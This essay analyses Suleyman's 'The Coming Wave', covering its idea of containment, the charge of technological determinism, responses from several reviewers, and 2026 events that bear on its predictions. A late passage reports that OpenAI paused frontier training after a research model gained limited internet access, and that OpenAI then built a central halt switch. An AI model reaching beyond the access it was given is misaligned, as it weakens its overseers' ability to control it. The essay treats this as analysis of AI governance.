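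This is wrong as a claim about definitions. In the glossary, which comes before chapter 1, containment already ranges from monitoring a technology to shutting it down. In chapter 3, Suleyman writes that in most cases it means "meaningful control", such as stopping one use or changing the direction of research. Jahangir (2024), in *Book review*, finds the same broad sense on pages 36 and 37, where it includes denying access to "harmful actors". The book also ends with more than ordinary regulation. In a passage that P2P Foundation quotes, Suleyman calls for some "anti-proliferation" and accepts that it would mean "real censorship", possibly across borders.

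Gregory is right, however, that Suleyman judges the past and the future by different standards. Suleyman does not count the Montreal Protocol as proper containment because it did not stop a wave of general-purpose technology, yet he counts export controls that slow AI for a time in some areas as a step towards containment. All ten of his steps could succeed and containment would still have failed by the strict standard. History contains many successes by the looser one, including the safe aircraft that Suleyman himself cites. The choice of standard also affects how the crossbow is classified, since Suleyman lists it as a weapon that people failed to refuse and Gregory as one that they regulate well enough.

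Suleyman responds to the examples of cars, planes and medicines by arguing that regulators deal with dangers they can anticipate. Regulation, he says, does not stop accidents or determined criminals, or remove the military reasons for pressing ahead. Gregory himself calls regulation "frustratingly slow", though often effective in the end. Slow correction was tolerable for cars because each crash killed a few people and legislators could learn as the deaths added up. It would help much less with an engineered pandemic, where the first failure might kill millions. This is the book's best argument for more than ordinary regulation, and it depends on how much harm a single mistake could do, not on whether technology moves in waves.

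## The objection that the metaphor assumes inevitability

### The objection as an argument

Suleyman and Bhaskar set out to investigate whether people can refuse or control AI and synthetic biology, but according to this objection, the wave metaphor already assumes they can't. No one makes a wave at sea, and the people in its path can't stop it. Calling a technology a wave therefore suggests, before giving any evidence, that nobody in particular is responsible for it and that the people it reaches have no say.

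Calling something a wave does not by itself imply that it is inevitable. People talk about waves of strikes or emigration, which consist entirely of human decisions, and a wave of strikes can end when employers and unions settle. But Suleyman and Bhaskar make readers less likely to think of this ordinary sense by beginning with "walls of water" and naming the god Enlil without giving his reasons for sending a flood.

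The book's glossary gives the objection firmer support. It defines a wave as technology that has already spread, yet most of the "emerging cluster" that it calls the coming wave had not spread in 2023. Calling the cluster a wave is therefore a prediction that reads like a description. The entry for the containment problem also describes technology as having a "predisposition" to diffuse widely. Readers who accept these definitions have accepted much of the book's case before they reach the prologue.

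The objection succeeds against Suleyman's definitions and opening pages, but it does not refute his argument from incentives. An argument is circular only if it needs its conclusion as a premise, and most of his case does not depend on the imagery of floods and waves. In chapter 8, he makes claims about how incentives lead states, companies and researchers to behave, and a critic has to answer those claims with evidence.

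### What each reviewer objects to

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and drives social change, with human choice playing a minor part. John Naughton, reviewing the book for *The Observer*, associated wave metaphors with technological determinists such as Alvin Toffler and thought that Suleyman sounded like one. Toffler, an American futurist, divided history into agricultural, industrial and post-industrial waves in *The Third Wave*, which is listed in the select bibliography of *The Coming Wave*. Suleyman's use of the same metaphor does not prove that he is a determinist. That depends on what he thinks causes technology to spread.

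In their review, Mitcham and Fuchs criticise the metaphor itself, describing the story of successive waves, which people must either ride or drown in, as "boilerplate". They observe that it turns any attempt to restrict a technology into "fighting the tide". They write that professional historians of technology would call the metaphor "simplistic" despite its emotional resonance, but they name no such historian and do not explain what it gets wrong. They nonetheless find Suleyman's arguments that containment is not possible "compelling", and direct most of their criticism at his policy proposals.

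Walden Bello, a retired professor at the University of the Philippines, takes nearly the opposite position in Foreign Policy In Focus. He uses the phrase "next wave" without objecting to it, but he finds Suleyman "overly deterministic" about how technology, society and politics affect one another. His example is the stirrup, which gave mounted soldiers an advantage in battle. By Bello's account, Suleyman credits it with creating feudal society, in which knights controlled the land and the peasants on it. The historian Lynn White Jr. made this argument famous in 1962, in another book listed in the bibliography, though White also held that a new device creates an opportunity without forcing anyone to take it. Bello is right to object to the stronger claim that stirrups were enough to produce European feudalism, since peoples of the Asian steppe rode with them for centuries without developing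 it.

Bello's larger complaint is that Suleyman neglects capitalism. Suleyman does discuss investors' hopes of a windfall, but Bello calls the discussion "superficial". In Bello's view, the large technology companies determine how fast AI spreads and what it is used for, so profitable uses come first and health care lags behind. They disagree about whether the profit motive can change. Suleyman counts it among the reasons AI is so hard to stop, whereas Bello regards it as a feature of one economic system and expects controls on profit to make containment "immeasurably easier". Such controls might slow the companies, but they would not end the rivalry between states.

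The American Conservative's *Can Populists Be Allowed Access to A.I.?* (2024) identifies the kind of inevitability more precisely. It reads Suleyman as believing that the incentives are "unstoppable", because AI is a "$100 trillion opportunity" and somebody will take it, rather than that history has a fixed direction. The review then accuses him of replacing the old myth of inevitability with a new one about *Homo technologicus*, a revolutionary type found mainly in Silicon Valley. This is a misreading, since in chapter 1 the phrase means the human species as a whole, "the technological animal". The review makes a stronger objection when it asks who benefits from the argument. If AI is coming anyway, the remaining question is who should control it, and Suleyman runs a company that would like that control. His interest in the answer is a good reason to check the steps of his argument, though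 it does not make the argument wrong.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, was much friendlier in *The Washington Post* and called Suleyman's framing "quite reasonable and helpful". The full review, reposted as phpfastnews' *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman* (2024), shows that he was praising the advice to look at what a group of technologies enables people to do, instead of at each technology separately. He also accepted that technological waves are "nearly unstoppable" and added that people should not want to stop them. But he criticised Suleyman for taking exponential progress as a given. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and he could already point to the high cost of running chatbots, their tendency to state falsehoods confidently, and Microsoft's failure to take search users from Google.

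Scott Shapiro raised a related doubt in his review. He pointed to the AI winters, when progress disappointed investors and funding fell sharply, and to legal and cultural pushback against AI. These are evidence that progress can stall and that people can resist a technology that works.

The reviews by Mitcham and Fuchs, Bello, *The American Conservative* and Giansiracusa do not mention the flood myths. Khooshabeh and Underwood mention them approvingly in their review for *Joint Force Quarterly*.

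### Suleyman's reply

Suleyman rejects the charge of determinism. He argues that technology spreads because people want it, and that this is not "innate techno-determinism". In chapter 1, Suleyman and Bhaskar add that when technology harms people on a large scale, the failure "isn't intrinsic to technology" but depends on the setting in which people use it, how they govern it and who holds power.

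In chapter 3, Suleyman writes that makers "quickly lose control" of what they invent. Gutenberg wanted to make money by printing Bibles, but his press helped set off the Reformation. Early enthusiasts for the car expected it to rid cities of horse dung and had no idea of global warming. But Suleyman still holds inventors responsible, writing that decisions technologists and societies make "at the source" "can still shape outcomes".

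These examples show that effects are hard to predict, not that they are inevitable. They even count against strict determinism, because nobody could have predicted the Reformation by studying the printing press alone. It also depended on the church having many critics and on readers wanting what they wrote. A society that fails to foresee a harm can still respond once it appears, if there is enough time.

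The bibliography shows that Suleyman and Bhaskar knew the debate. It lists two books by the political theorist Langdon Winner, *Autonomous Technology* and *The Whale and the Reactor*, and a collection edited by Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx, *Does Technology Drive History?* Winner argued that people sleepwalk through the changes technology makes to their lives, which implies they could wake up. Smith and Marx distinguished hard determinism, in which technology itself has the power to cause change, from soft determinism, in which technology has great influence but people drive it for economic, political and cultural reasons.

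Suleyman's reply fits soft determinism, but several of his other statements do not. In chapter 1, he and Bhaskar call expansion "the inherent nature of technology", describe progress as "beyond anyone's direct control", and predict that many states and groups will race ahead "regardless of efforts to regulate and control" them. Later, they imagine robots that are as dexterous as people, take instructions in plain English, and cost as much as a microwave, and they call this "utterly inevitable over a twenty-year horizon".

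Most of these lines can be read as shorthand for the softer view that AI is very likely to spread given what states and companies want, with "inherent nature" as a loose way of saying so. But if demand explains the spread, a technology should stop spreading when people no longer want it or cannot get the parts, whereas something that expands by nature would carry on. Suleyman's own proposals make sense only if the explanation is demand, because export controls and licences work by changing what people can get and what they gain from it.

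"People want it" also does not specify which people. A government may want surveillance software that its citizens would refuse, and a company may want to automate jobs that its staff would like to keep. Suleyman and Bhaskar acknowledge this, writing that those racing ahead take risks that affect everyone, "whether we like it or not". Demand can explain why a technology spreads, but it does not show that the people who live with the technology chose it.

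Suleyman's own career complicates the idea that nobody causes the wave. He recalls that in 2010 almost nobody was talking seriously about AI, and that human-level AI felt like a "quixotic" goal when he and his friends founded DeepMind. By 2023 it had become "seemingly inevitable". In between, a fairly small number of people decided to found laboratories, fund them and publish the results. As Bello recounts, Suleyman traces China's national push in AI to 2017, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's best player of the board game Go. If that is right, one company's decision to hold a match intensified the race that Suleyman now finds so hard to stop. Others might have built similar systems later, but by his own account a delay of some years would be very valuable.

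This history fits the historian Thomas Hughes's idea of technological momentum, from the Smith and Marx collection, better than it fits a wave. Hughes argued that people can shape a large technological system fairly easily while it is young, but that changing it becomes harder as investment, jobs and habits build up around it. Momentum explains why AI might look unstoppable to someone inside the industry in 2023, and why early decisions matter so much.

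### Progress, spread and steering

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three separate claims as one: that AI will keep improving, that it will spread, and that nobody can steer it. A wave keeps moving, covers more ground and cannot be steered, but a technology can have one of these traits without another. Nuclear weapons became far more powerful without reaching many countries, and passenger planes spread around the world under strict safety rules. The robot prediction is about progress and price, so even if it comes true, it will not show that governments could not control where people may use the robots.

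The evidence of 2026 favours Suleyman over the reviewers who doubted him about progress. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI's abilities than most, had predicted that models would solve 32 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September. There was no new AI winter, and the problems with chatbots that Giansiracusa listed did not stop the models from improving. This progress was not inevitable, because it depended on companies continuing to spend enormous sums, but it would have been a mistake in 2023 to plan for a slowdown.

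The claim about spread has also held up well. Open-weight models are AI models whose makers publish the trained numbers, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put them only months behind the best closed models. Restrictions on chips did not prevent this. Bello notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already matched leading Western systems with much less advanced chips and at a much lower cost. A company or its government could still decide against publishing a model, but nobody can reliably recall one after thousands of people have copied it.

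The claim that nobody can steer AI has held up worst. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), Lawfare also reported that OpenAI had limited the first release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The official framework for access to new models is voluntary, but Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. Suleyman had recommended licences for the most advanced systems in 2023, as part of a list of measures that reviewers called mostly unattainable.

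OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It resumed frontier training with no live internet access, and built a central system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This system is close to the off switch Suleyman asked for, although it works only on computers that OpenAI controls.

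The Anthropic models were unavailable for less than three weeks and OpenAI's pause lasted eleven days, while competitors elsewhere were free to continue. Suleyman could fairly reply that he never denied that one government can restrain one company for a time, and that his account of incentives predicts the quick return to work. But the events do refute chapter 1's stronger claim that the race goes on regardless of efforts to control it. They don't show whether several governments could sustain a restriction for years, or apply one to models that anybody can download.

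In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a way to accept rapid progress without accepting that society can only brace for it. They expect AI to be transformative and its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that how quickly it affects society will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the technology. A hospital that buys an AI system still has to retrain its staff, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. At each step, people can object or do things differently. The three therefore urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

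Their argument is strongest for effects that depend on institutions, such as changes in employment, medicine or government. It is weaker for the engineered pathogens that the professor warned of at the seminar on technology risks. Someone who wants to release a pathogen does not have to retrain a workforce or get a committee's approval, and slow hospitals and ministries would delay the defence more than the attack.
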